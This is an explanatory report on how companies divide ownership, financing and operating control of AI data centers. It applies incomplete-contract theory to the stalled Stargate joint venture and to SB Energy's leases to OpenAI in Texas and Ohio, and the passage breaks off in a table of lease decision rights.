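# Control and Governance of Jointly Financed AI Data Centers

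## The parts of an AI data center and the roles that partners divide

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. The industry calls the computers' processing capacity compute, and AI developers (companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train and run the models) now need gigawatts of it. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks these sites through satellite images and building permits. Its explainer *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of building and equipping the campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, at $32 billion. The campus needs about as much electricity as Seattle.

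Google and Meta own much of the compute they use, while OpenAI and Anthropic rely far more on other companies to finance, build and run theirs. A compute consortium is a group of companies that jointly finance, build and supply data centers mainly for one AI developer, whether they set up a joint company or only sign linked contracts. Either way, they divide the decision rights, which are the authority, by contract or ownership, to settle particular questions, such as who may enter the building, which job gets the chips first, and which machines to shut down when the grid runs short of power. Who holds a decision right depends on which part of the data center it concerns.

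### Five layers

The first layer is land and power. A large site needs a substation to connect it to the grid, and many sites also have their own gas turbines. Abilene was to start on gas and add grid power as it grew. Diesel generators provide backup power during outages. Running this layer means buying electricity and fuel, balancing the load, testing the generators and complying with the air permit. A utility normally runs the grid side, while the company that owns the site, or an energy firm it hires, runs the rest. Some operators also agree to draw less power during peak demand, around 1% to 5% of the time according to Epoch AI, in return for power they could not otherwise get.

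The second layer is the building and its cooling. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, in a cabinet a little over two meters tall. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for an ordinary data center rack. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and transfers the heat to water. Chillers or cooling towers then release the heat outdoors. The site owner (the company that owns the building and leases it out) or a contractor usually maintains the pumps and chillers, fixes leaks and guards the doors, though a tenant can take on this work.

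The next part is the chips and servers, which Epoch AI divides into GPUs, the servers that hold them along with ordinary processors and storage, and the switches and management machines that connect the servers. IT capacity, the usual measure of a site's size, is the electrical power available to this equipment, excluding cooling and lighting. A cloud provider, a company that rents out computing, typically does the daily work of installing racks, replacing failed parts, updating low-level software and keeping the network running.

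The fourth layer, the cloud software, assigns chips to each job, moves data, keeps customers' work separate and restarts jobs on spare machines when hardware fails. Cloud providers such as Oracle, Microsoft and CoreWeave usually run it, but an AI developer that rents a whole cluster may install its own scheduler.

The top layer consists of the workloads, which are training runs and the services that answer users' requests. The AI developer almost always operates this layer. Its staff choose the data, start and stop runs, decide which version of a model goes to customers, and look after the model weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

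### Who funds, owns, operates, supplies and uses

A company can put money into a data center without owning any of it, own it without running it, or run it without being the customer. Suppose a hypothetical one-gigawatt campus brings together five companies:

| Company | Role | What it owns | Layers it operates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Funder: lends the construction money | A claim to repayment | None |
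| Site owner | Owner | Land and buildings | Land and power; building and cooling |
| Chip maker | Supplier: sells the servers | Nothing on site | None |
| Cloud provider | Operator | The servers it bought | Chips and servers; cloud software |
| AI developer | User | The model weights | Workloads |

Three of these companies could truthfully say they operate the campus, because each controls something different. The site owner's staff can cut the power to every machine in the hall, but they can't learn what the machines compute from running the chillers. The cloud provider can suspend a customer's account, and only the AI developer chooses what the model learns.

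Giving a partner "operational responsibility" therefore settles very little unless the layer is specified. The phrase comes from SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the founding statement of the best-known compute consortium. The statement gives that responsibility to OpenAI, but a few lines later it states that Oracle, Nvidia and OpenAI will together "build and operate this computing system". Both can be true if they refer to different layers.

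Real sites can involve more parties than the hypothetical one. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the financing of Lake Mariner, one of five projects under construction for Anthropic. Institutional investors lent $3.2 billion. TeraWulf brought the site and set up the project companies that own the buildings. Fluidstack, a cloud firm, rents the buildings and provides Anthropic with their capacity and operating services. Google has promised to absorb part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. This makes Google a guarantor, and the deal depends on its promise even if it never has to pay.

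Outsiders often cannot fill in such a table. Epoch AI's analysts can estimate a building's IT capacity by counting the fans on its chillers, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* says they sometimes do not know who uses a data center or what share of it, because the rental deals are often secret.

### Three legal forms

Partners connect these roles in three main ways. In a joint company, each partner holds shares in a new firm that owns the assets. The partners settle disagreements through the firm's board and shareholder votes, under rules they negotiated at the start.

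Under a lease, the owner keeps the property and a tenant pays rent to use it for a set number of years. KBRA (2026), a credit rating agency, describes a large example in Washtenaw County, Michigan. Related Digital and Blackstone formed a company to finance a 974-megawatt campus with $14 billion of notes, and a unit of Oracle rents the entire campus under four "triple-net" leases. The tenant in a triple-net lease pays the property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent, so the owner's position resembles a lender's.

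Under a cloud service contract, the provider keeps control of the rooms and machines, runs them, and sells the customer processing time or reserved capacity.

These arrangements can be layered, as when a cloud provider leases the data centers it uses. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave, which sells cloud services, had $39.1 billion of future data center lease agreements in late 2025, compared with $56 billion of contracted customer revenue. An AI developer that buys from such a provider depends on leases it did not sign and may never have read.

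### Why an AI developer takes partners

The most obvious reason partners divide these roles is cost. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that each gigawatt of IT capacity requires $38 billion of capital, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the facility, land and utility works. The estimate is about $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power, because cooling and other overheads use some of that power.

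Quoted costs per gigawatt vary, partly because people count the power of different equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave $44 billion per gigawatt of server power alone. Including the 14% more power that Epoch AI adds for other IT equipment lowers the figure to between $38 billion and $39 billion, which agrees with the estimate above. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, has said that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information.

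A one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year in a model by Epoch AI, which spreads the upfront cost over the life of the equipment and adds running costs. Electricity accounts for only roughly $0.6 billion of this, based on the model's inputs. The life of the chips matters far more, and whoever owns them bears the risk that they don't last. The annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the IT equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

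OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. At the lower figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, adding ten gigawatts would take $300 billion of capital. That is six times the $50 billion that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend on compute in 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic have weaker credit than their size suggests, which makes it harder to borrow the difference. Hoffman (2026), in *AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen*, notes that OpenAI lacks an investment-grade rating, which agencies give to borrowers they consider fairly safe, and that Nvidia is in effect lending OpenAI its own rating so that OpenAI can rent a data center from SoftBank. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of more than a trillion dollars, but bond managers still expected the main agencies to rate its debt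 one or two notches below investment grade, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears*. Many pension funds and insurers are not allowed to buy bonds rated that low.

A strong partner improves the terms for everyone because lenders look at the tenant's credit more than the building. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) advises that the quality of the tenant and the guarantee behind it limit how high a data center bond can be rated. The debt that paid for Anthropic's chips, which Epoch AI examined in its financing study, gives some idea of what a guarantee is worth. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on a large portion backed by the chip company Broadcom and demanded 8.5% on the portion without its backing. The gap overstates the value of Broadcom's backing, because the lenders without it are also repaid last.

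The remaining reason is speed. Among the sites in Epoch AI's database in November 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of site power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Building is faster on a site that already has its grid connection, permits and construction crew than on an empty field, and many different companies own such sites. Anthropic and Fluidstack can build in parallel by renting from several of them. The five projects total 1.43 gigawatts of IT capacity, and the largest accounts for less than a third of it.

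### Residual control and hold-up

Dividing the work this way leaves a great deal to contracts, which can list specific rights but can't cover everything that might happen. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) bases a theory of the firm on this limit. Residual control is the authority to decide whatever the contract omits, and the paper defines owning an asset as having that authority over it. In the paper's example, a publisher orders a set number of books from a printer. If the book sells well and the contract has no clause on a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one.

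Data center contracts leave many decisions open. For example, an AI developer may want denser racks that need new cooling pipes, which the lease does not mention. The site owner can then decide whether to allow the pipes or charge for permission. Grossman and Hart add in a footnote that even the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right, in which case a partner who did not negotiate inspection rights needs the owner's permission to inspect.

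Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership of an asset as a single right, the right to exclude others from using it. This right lets an owner dismiss one worker and keep the rest, whereas a customer who buys a service can only stop dealing with the whole supplier, including its staff and machines. Unless its cloud contract says otherwise, an AI developer that distrusts one of the provider's technicians is in the customer's position. Hart and Moore also argue that a company can get a share of another's earnings by contract, and needs ownership only if it wants control.

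Residual control matters most when one party has made an investment that is useful only in its relationship with the other. *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart's Nobel lecture (2017), describes a power plant built beside a coal mine. Years later the plant needs low-ash coal, but the contract does not specify ash content, and the mine can charge a high price for the change because hauling coal from elsewhere is too expensive. Economists call this hold-up. A company that foresees it may not invest at all.

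Hart and Moore illustrate the problem with a numerical example about a chef, a skipper and a tycoon on a yacht, and the same numbers can be applied to a data center. A cloud provider could spend $100 million fitting out a hall for one AI developer's unusual hardware. The hall would then be worth $240 million to that developer and nothing to anybody else, and the parties cannot write a binding agreement beforehand. A third company owns the building. Once the cloud provider has spent its money, it needs the developer as a customer and the site owner's permission to use the hall. If the three split the $240 million equally, the cloud provider gets $80 million and loses $20 million overall. Because it expects this loss, it does not build, and the parties miss out on a net gain of $140 million.

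If the AI developer owns the building instead, only two parties bargain, because the old owner's staff are replaceable. The cloud provider then gets $120 million, so it builds. It would also build if it owned the hall itself. The equal split is an assumption, but the result comes from having one more party with the power to refuse.

Partners do write long, binding agreements. Fluidstack's lease at Lake Mariner, for example, runs for an initial ten years, with options to extend. Hart accepts that a contract can prevent hold-up where it can specify the investment itself, for instance through an upfront payment. Common ownership also has a drawback. If the power plant buys the mine, the mine's manager has less reason to come up with improvements, because a new boss can veto them or take part of the gain.

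Even so, the theory fits compute consortia awkwardly. Hart and Moore conclude that assets which are useless apart should have one owner, but a consortium often gives the chips to one company and the building around them to another. One possible reply is that the two are still useful apart, since chips can be moved and a site with power can probably find another tenant while such sites are scarce. A likelier explanation is that the AI developer cannot afford to own both. The basic model assumes that the parties can afford whatever arrangement suits them best, which is not true of a developer that cannot finance ten gigawatts.

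Once lenders fill that gap, ownership comes with conditions. Grossman and Hart observe that a firm may be unable to sell its own machine without the consent of the lenders who hold it as collateral. Hart describes a model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton in which the manager keeps control while things go well and the investor takes over when they go badly. Venture capital contracts often work this way, with the investor gaining votes or board seats if earnings or net worth fall below a set level.

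## The Stargate joint venture: planned division of control and what happened

Stargate began as a plan for a joint company. Donald Trump presented it at the White House on January 21, 2025, with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. A year later the joint company reportedly had no employees, but several sites carrying the Stargate name were under construction. OpenAI had arranged those sites through separate contracts with Oracle, SoftBank and others.

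### The design of January 2025

In the founding statement, which SoftBank published, the partners describe "a new company" that intends to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI and to start deploying $100 billion immediately. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Emirati investment firm MGX would provide the initial equity (the money that shareholders put in). SoftBank took "financial responsibility", OpenAI took "operational responsibility", and Masayoshi Son was to be chairman.

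The statement also lists Arm, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and OpenAI as technology partners. Arm, Microsoft and Nvidia are not listed as equity funders, so they presumably had no vote. Microsoft still had to approve the plan because it held the exclusive right to build new computing infrastructure for OpenAI. It accepted a right of first refusal instead, so OpenAI had to offer it new deals before anyone else.

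The companies did not announce how much each would pay. The next day, Altman told colleagues that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion and that OpenAI would effectively hold 40% of the venture, according to The Information. That implied another 40% for SoftBank. Press reports said Oracle and MGX would contribute about $7 billion each. The rest would come from loans and from limited partners, who invest without taking part in management. OpenAI and SoftBank did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the $19 billion, according to Business Recorder's *OpenAI, SoftBank each commit $19bn to Stargate AI data center*.

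These contributions add up to $52 billion, about half of the $100 billion that the partners promised to deploy first. OpenAI's $19 billion is about 37% of the $52 billion, so the 40% was either approximate or slightly more than its cash alone would have bought. OpenAI was to put in as much equity as SoftBank, so SoftBank's "financial responsibility" did not mean paying for everything. More likely, it meant finding lenders and outside investors for the rest of the $100 billion.

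A person familiar with the deal said the joint company would have its own chief executive and a separate board, which the founding members would appoint. In the same story, carried by Cyprus Mail, this person also attributed "governance rights and operational control" to OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the new capacity would serve OpenAI exclusively, and Altman told his colleagues that Stargate would be a kind of extension of OpenAI. It is unclear whether Son, who was to chair the company, saw it the same way.

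The partners never published any rules for settling disagreements. Outsiders don't know how many directors each partner could appoint, what majority a decision needed, or whether any partner had a veto. A joint venture agreement usually lists the decisions that need the consent of every major partner, such as the yearly budget or a large loan. It may also include a way to break a deadlock, such as giving the chairman a casting vote or letting one partner buy out the other. Stargate's partners may have agreed on such clauses in private, or they may never have agreed on them. In January they wrote that they were still finalizing "definitive agreements".

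They also did not specify who would choose the sites. Choosing a site could count as a financial decision, because the site's price and power supply determine much of what the investors pay, or as an operational one, because the user needs the capacity by a certain date. Site selection was one of the first disputes the press reported.

### Separate deals replace the joint company

Oracle's executives gave the earliest signs of delay. On an earnings call in early 2025, Ellison said that Oracle had not yet signed any Stargate contract but that he expected a first large one "fairly soon", according to Data Center Dynamics. On the next call, in June, an analyst asked whether Oracle's growth forecast included Stargate and noted that investors did not know Oracle's financial share. Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, replied that "Stargate is still in formation", according to MarketBeat's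 *Oracle Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Asianet Newsable quotes her as adding that some of Oracle's business with OpenAI was very much part of its future. Oracle was therefore already counting on direct sales to OpenAI while the joint company was still being formed.

Catz's remark is stronger evidence than most of what followed, because she made it under her own name to investors, whom a chief executive may not lawfully mislead. It leaves some doubt about what "in formation" meant, however. The partners had already registered Stargate LLC in Delaware, and six weeks after her remark, *SoftBank-OpenAI's $500-bn AI project struggles to take off* (Brown and Jin, 2025) described a "newly formed company". The two descriptions can both be accurate if the partners had registered the company but had not agreed on how to fund and run it.

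Brown and Jin of the Wall Street Journal reported that this company had not completed a single data center deal in six months. SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed over crucial terms, including where to build. Shanthi M (2026) explains in *Stargate AI Megaproject Falters?* that they disagreed in part over how much to build on sites tied to SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed energy developer. Their near-term goal had shrunk to one small data center by the end of the year, likely in Ohio, according to a summary by TipRanks. Meanwhile, OpenAI had gone ahead without SoftBank, agreeing to pay Oracle more than $30 billion a year for data center capacity and signing a smaller deal with CoreWeave.

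Altman gave employees a very different account in the same week. Axios' *OpenAI's data center ambitions collide with reality* (2025) quotes his memo about a 4.5-gigawatt expansion of the work with Oracle: "With this deal, we expect we will exceed the $500 billion commitment". In January, the $500 billion was what the joint company intended to invest, but Altman was now counting a contract between OpenAI and Oracle towards it. The Information wrote at the time that OpenAI had "expanded the definition of Stargate". Bloomberg News reported in August that the original project had not started and that its partners had raised none of the $500 billion.

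The new definition became official on September 23, 2025, when OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more sites. They had picked them from over 300 proposals in more than 30 states. In the joint announcement, which SoftBank (2025) published, each site has a developer:

| Developer working with OpenAI | New sites | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Shackelford County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; an undisclosed site in the Midwest | Over 5.5 gigawatts, including a possible 600-megawatt expansion near Abilene |
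| SoftBank, with its company SB Energy in Milam County | Lordstown, Ohio; Milam County, Texas | Up to 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months |

The joint company is not named as the developer of any of them. SoftBank, which in January had financial responsibility for the whole project, was now developing about a fifth of this capacity. The announcement describes Stargate as "OpenAI's overarching AI infrastructure platform", and its total of nearly 7 gigawatts includes projects with CoreWeave, which had no role in the January statement. SoftBank and Oracle issued the announcement jointly with OpenAI, so they had at least publicly accepted this new use of the name.

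Abilene, which all three call the flagship site, did not fit the January design either. A group that included the builder Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital was developing the campus, and Oracle was renting it. By September 2025 OpenAI was running early training and inference workloads there (inference means using a finished model to answer requests). Construction could therefore go well even though the joint company was making no progress.

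### OpenAI's attempt to own its data centers

In February 2026 The Information published a longer account of the previous year, based partly on information from three people involved in what it called the "shelved idea". The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* summarizes its main findings. The joint venture had hired no staff and was not developing any data centers. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had argued about who was responsible for what and how to structure their collaboration. They also disagreed about leadership and financial responsibility, according to Chen's *Stargate delays push OpenAI to seek cloud compute alternatives*. All three companies declined to comment.

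When the venture stalled, OpenAI tried to build its own data centers. It wanted to avoid depending on cloud providers, which can cost more in the long run, according to Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners*. But lenders would not back billion-dollar projects for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model.

It is less clear whether lenders refused outright. The Decoder writes that OpenAI could not get financing, while Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* reports that it could not get financing "on competitive terms". If the second account is right, OpenAI could perhaps have borrowed at a high interest rate but decided that renting was cheaper. That would fit the remarks of its finance chief, Sarah Friar, who at Davos described working with partners as a deliberate way to protect the balance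 sheet. Sachin Katti, also speaking for OpenAI, was more open about the constraint. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters* quotes him as saying that lenders "are very conservative on how they want to invest, and understandably so." Keith Heyde, the director of physical infrastructure who had argued for in-house data centers, left before OpenAI reorganized the Stargate leadership.

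The order of events is also unclear. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI went back to Oracle and SoftBank only after lenders had turned it down, and the expanded Oracle deal followed in July 2025. That would place OpenAI's attempt in the first half of the year, but Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI was trying for much of 2025. One Texas site may explain the difference. OpenAI was planning a one-gigawatt data center there, put it on hold while negotiating with Oracle, and then resumed the project with SoftBank. OpenAI and SoftBank also fought over control, and only after a long meeting at SoftBank's Tokyo headquarters did they agree that SoftBank would own the data center and OpenAI would be the tenant and control the design.

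OpenAI turned to other suppliers because of the delays. It had not secured the 10 gigawatts of commitments it wanted from SoftBank and Oracle by the end of 2025, so it signed deals with Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and the chip companies AMD and Cerebras.

The Decoder, Tom's Hardware, Sherwood News and Chen all retell the same report, so their agreement does not confirm it. Three insiders are probably enough to establish that the venture had no employees, which any of the partners' managers would have known, though the partners may have lent it some of their own people. The insiders are much weaker evidence about who blocked what, because readers do not know which companies they worked for and each partner had a reason to blame the others for a failed project.

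### What "Stargate" came to mean

In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft used the name Stargate for a planned $100 billion supercomputer. It then became the name of the joint company that Trump presented, and by September 2025 it covered nearly all the large data center projects that OpenAI was pursuing with partners in the United States.

In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in practice abandoned the joint venture in favor of large two-party deals. OpenAI replied that Stargate is an "umbrella for our compute strategy", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. Its executives also told the newspaper that the guiding principle was still to build more compute, according to Newsquawk's *OpenAI’s USD 500bln "Stargate" plan to secure computing power is being reworked*. They did not claim that the joint company was still active.

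OpenAI published its own version, *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), on April 29. The post calls Stargate a "long-term effort" and says that its "financing models and partnership structures may evolve". It does not mention SoftBank, which had been one of the two lead partners.

The goal changed along with the name. In the founding statement of January 2025, the partners promised to invest $500 billion and gave no figure in gigawatts. By September 2025 they were describing that promise as a "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment". In an April 2026 post, OpenAI omitted the dollar figure and described the January 2025 commitment as securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. OpenAI could meet this version of the goal by renting capacity, without investing through the joint company.

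OpenAI wrote in the post that it had already passed 10 gigawatts and had added more than 3 in the previous 90 days. If the total was only slightly above 10 in April, it was around 7 in late January. In September, the partners had expected to reach 10 by the end of 2025, so the post is consistent with The Information's report of a missed target. The total counts capacity that OpenAI had arranged to use, most of which did not exist yet. OpenAI had only about 1.9 gigawatts of working capacity in 2025.

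Later deals were also between two parties. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The lease matches the whole original target and makes a SoftBank company OpenAI's landlord. On November 20 Oracle said its own infrastructure contract with OpenAI was fully funded, after raising about $10 billion in stock and $10 billion in debt that month (CNA, *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*). As of December 2026, none of the partners appears to have announced a chief executive or any staff for the joint company, or said that it was dissolved, so Stargate LLC may well still exist as an empty company.

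### Why the joint company failed

The reported shares of 40% each for SoftBank and OpenAI made it easy for them to block one another, but did not make a deadlock inevitable. If votes followed shares, a simple majority was enough, and Oracle and MGX held 10% each, either lead partner could have outvoted the other by winning over both smaller shareholders, for a total of 60%. With only one of them, it would have had exactly half, not a majority. A lasting deadlock would have required the smaller shareholders to split, or SoftBank and OpenAI to have vetoes. Lead partners often have vetoes, but nobody has reported any here.

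A tie-breaking rule might not have helped much. A board can approve a site, but it cannot make OpenAI sign up to use it or make SoftBank find lenders for it unless they have already promised to. If Catz was right that the venture was still forming in June 2025, the partners may never have reached a vote. OpenAI and SoftBank also fought over control of the Texas site, but they negotiated that deal between themselves, outside the joint company, so clearer voting rules would not have settled the dispute.

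Lenders' doubts about OpenAI better explain why it gave up on owning data centers. SoftBank's financial responsibility for the joint company was meant to get around those doubts. But OpenAI was to be the company's only customer, so unless SoftBank or Oracle guaranteed the payments, a lender would still have depended on OpenAI to pay its bills. Under the arrangement that replaced the joint company, Oracle borrows the money, according to Sherwood News, so lenders can also look to Oracle for repayment.

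Later events abroad also suggest that credit mattered. An unnamed person told the Financial Times that they preferred Microsoft to OpenAI as a tenant because "they are more creditworthy". Microsoft took over the lease of a site in Narvik, Norway, that OpenAI had planned to use. OpenAI also put a British project on hold and blamed regulation and energy costs, but the United Kingdom's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the only thing that had changed was "the financing environment for OpenAI". Narayan had an interest in defending British regulation.

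Doubts about OpenAI's credit are not the whole explanation. OpenAI raised $110 billion from investors in early 2026 and still did not return to the joint company, though by then it had other suppliers and may simply have no longer needed the joint company. The doubts also don't explain why OpenAI quarreled with SoftBank about where to build.

The split between financial risk and operating authority comes closer to explaining that quarrel. Whoever runs a data center wants it early and built to the latest standard, and will care less about the cost if somebody else is paying a large part of it. SoftBank also had an interest in which sites were chosen, through SB Energy. If the joint company had two equally good sites to choose from and SB Energy's cost $1 billion more, SoftBank and OpenAI, as 40% shareholders, would each bear $400 million of the difference. But if SoftBank owned SB Energy outright,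 it would also collect the extra $1 billion and come out $600 million ahead before SB Energy's own costs, while OpenAI would get nothing in return. The two companies could therefore disagree about every site even if both behaved sensibly.

This is only a guess about the dispute, because no report gives the terms SB Energy offered. Its sites may have been cheaper or had power sooner, in which case SoftBank was right to press for them. Companies also often carry the financial risk of a building that another company operates in, as landlords do. Landlords and tenants avoid most disputes by writing down the rent, the length of the lease and who pays for repairs, whereas the Stargate partners' statement described their division of responsibilities in half a sentence.

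Residual control helps explain why that brevity was a problem. If the joint company had owned the data centers, every question the agreements left open would have gone to its board. These might have included whether to replace the chips early, whether to rent spare capacity to another AI developer, or which campus to finish first if money ran short. OpenAI's "operational responsibility" might have covered some of them, but SoftBank could have called the same questions financial. Until the partners had settled who controlled the board, neither could know who would make the final decisions about billions of dollars of equipment.

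SoftBank and OpenAI also had reason to worry about hold-up. SoftBank would have helped pay for buildings designed around one customer, which could later ask for lower charges. OpenAI would have planned its training runs around machines it could not replace quickly, so its partners could have charged it for every change. With separate contracts, OpenAI had to satisfy only one partner at a time, so a dispute with SoftBank no longer stopped it from signing with Oracle.

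The theory of Grossman, Hart and Moore also helps explain why OpenAI next tried to own its data centers. Ownership would have given it residual control, so it would not have needed a partner's consent. OpenAI could not finance this, so companies that could raise the money became the owners, and OpenAI had to negotiate for specific rights, such as the control over design it obtained in Texas.

The same events could also fit a simpler dispute about money, in which each partner wanted a larger share of the profits. Tom's Hardware describes the partners as fighting over "ultimate control", but the only disputed decision named in the published accounts is the location of the sites. The partners have not released the draft agreements, which would show how much of the argument was about control and how much was about money.

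## Leased campuses: who designs, owns and operates the site

OpenAI and SoftBank ended their fight over the Texas data center by making SoftBank the owner and OpenAI the tenant. OpenAI has since leased far more capacity under the same arrangement from SB Energy, which SoftBank controls. SB Energy began in 2019 as a renewable energy company and turned to AI data centers only in 2025 (Latitude Media, 2026). By November 2026 it had contracts for 8.8 gigawatts of IT capacity at three campuses, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), an automated summary of SB Energy's filings. OpenAI was to use all but 50 megawatts of that capacity, none of which was running yet.

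SB Energy filed a prospectus for a planned stock market listing on August 31, 2026, and has since amended it. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose their main contracts and risks, so outsiders know more about these leases than about most AI data center deals. SB Energy's spokesperson had repeatedly described its Cosmos campus in Austin as a research and development site, but the company calls it a data center dozens of times in the prospectus, according to Haaland (2026), *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center*.

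### From empty land to rent

A site owner starts with land and a plan for power, and it needs a tenant early. The Real Deal (2025) reported that in June 2025 SB Energy was planning a $3 billion data center in Milam County, northeast of Austin, but county officials would not consider a tax break until the company had found a tenant. Lenders are similarly cautious because they expect to be repaid from the rent.

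The tenant usually signs a lease of 15 to 20 years before the building exists. At Cosmos, a SoftBank affiliate will rent about 50 megawatts for an initial 15 years for roughly $2.5 billion in total, or $50 billion per gigawatt. The tenant is often a subsidiary with little money of its own, so the site owner asks a stronger company to guarantee the rent. The tenant of the first building in Ohio is Vela I Holdings, an OpenAI affiliate, and OpenAI Global guarantees the lease, according to *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026).

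After the lease is signed, the site owner raises the money and builds. Quartr puts SB Energy's planned spending on data centers at $173 billion over about six years, almost 40 times the company's debt in September 2026. SB Energy expects its data center contracts to bring in about $430 billion. If they all ran for 20 years, the average annual income would be about 12% of the planned spending, and SB Energy would have to pay its interest from that income.

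This leaves little room for expensive loans. In December 2026 The Information reported that SB Energy was discussing interest rates in the "high teens" with lenders for a data center that OpenAI will lease. Reuters relayed the report in *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* but could not verify it. If SB Energy borrowed the full cost of an average site at such a rate, the interest alone would exceed the rent. Such a loan makes sense only for part of the cost, or as short-term funding until the building opens and a cheaper loan can replace it.

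The tenant also brings a design, or at least a list of requirements, because it knows which machines it wants to install. SB Energy supplies everything up to and including the racks, and its customers bring the servers and chips. OpenAI, for example, was negotiating to install Jalapeno, a chip it designed with Broadcom, in about 300 megawatts of the data center described in the December report. Before a tenant accepts a hall, engineers normally run electric heaters in place of the servers to check that the power and cooling work at full load, and rent usually starts after that.

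### Milam County: OpenAI's design in SB Energy's building

On January 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had signed a 1.2-gigawatt lease in Milam County and had chosen SB Energy to build and operate the site. This is probably the site that OpenAI and SoftBank had fought over, since it is the only Texas campus that OpenAI is known to rent from a SoftBank company. Quartr lists the site's IT capacity as 753 megawatts. The 1.2-gigawatt figure presumably covers power for the whole site and may include a later phase.

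OpenAI's control over the design is less certain than The Information's account of the Tokyo meeting implies. In the January announcement, OpenAI, SoftBank and SB Energy formed a "non-exclusive preferred partnership" to combine "OpenAI's first-party data center design" with SB Energy's skill in construction and energy. The plan is for building many sites and does not specify who makes the final decisions on any one of them.

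OpenAI and SB Energy published nearly identical text on the same day, but OpenAI credited both companies with designing the Milam County site to use little water, while SB Energy (2026) credited only itself. The difference may just be publicity, but it would also fit a division of work in which OpenAI specifies the halls that hold its machines and SB Energy engineers the cooling and power around them. SB Energy had the staff for this because it had recently bought Studio 151, an engineering and operations company that had worked on 20 data center campuses, some with OpenAI.

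### PORTS-Pike: one campus, 17 leases

The Ohio campus is more than ten times as large. SB Energy will "build, own and operate" the 10-gigawatt PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County, and OpenAI will use 8 gigawatts of IT capacity there for 20 years, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI*. The law firm refers to a single lease, but OpenAI signed 17, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The $5.5 Billion Perk SoftBank’s Data-Center Venture Offered to Land OpenAI*. Pike County's (2026) proposed terms for SB Energy provide for up to 17 buildings, so each lease probably covers one building, with about 470 megawatts of IT capacity. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and construction to continue until 2032, as Deutscher reported, so the last lease could run until about 2052.

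Separate leases let SB Energy finance and sell each building individually. According to Perera, a document SB Energy filed in November 2026 allows the landlord of the first building to sell it with its lease. Unless the leases give OpenAI a say in such sales, OpenAI could end up with several landlords on one campus, including some it would not have chosen.

Operating the site covers the buildings, their cooling and the on-site electrical equipment, but not the gas plant that is supposed to power them. According to SB Energy's prospectus, a SoftBank affiliate outside SB Energy's own group is developing the plant, which the US government will own. Latitude Media points out that, according to the prospectus, the plant still lacks financing and contracts. SB Energy could therefore finish a building and have no electricity for it. Whether OpenAI then owes rent would depend on whether a building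 without power counts as ready under the lease.

OpenAI also gave up some of its freedom to choose the chips. Kirkland & Ellis calls Nvidia the exclusive supplier of AI computing equipment at PORTS-Pike, but the exclusivity covers only the first half of the site, according to people familiar with the deal cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*.

SB Energy still has to hire most of the people who will run the campus. It had 223 employees when it filed for its listing, according to Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy*. Pike County expects about 2,500 permanent jobs at the site, though contractors and OpenAI may employ many of those workers.

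To avoid relying on any single partner, the county's draft terms define "the Company" as SB Energy together with its affiliates, the project's owners, tenants and operators, and their successors. This group would pay up to $1.5 billion in exchange for a 15-year property tax exemption for each building. The partners would have to agree among themselves on who pays.

### Who decides during the lease

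Reporters and analysts have concentrated on the money in SB Energy's leases and on what happens if OpenAI stops paying. For most other decisions, the best guide is common practice in leases of whole data centers, although the parties can change any part of it:

| Decision | The tenant usually | The site owner usually |
|---|---|---|
| Design changes | Requests the change and pays for the extra cost and delay | Has to approve anything that affects the structure, power or cooling |
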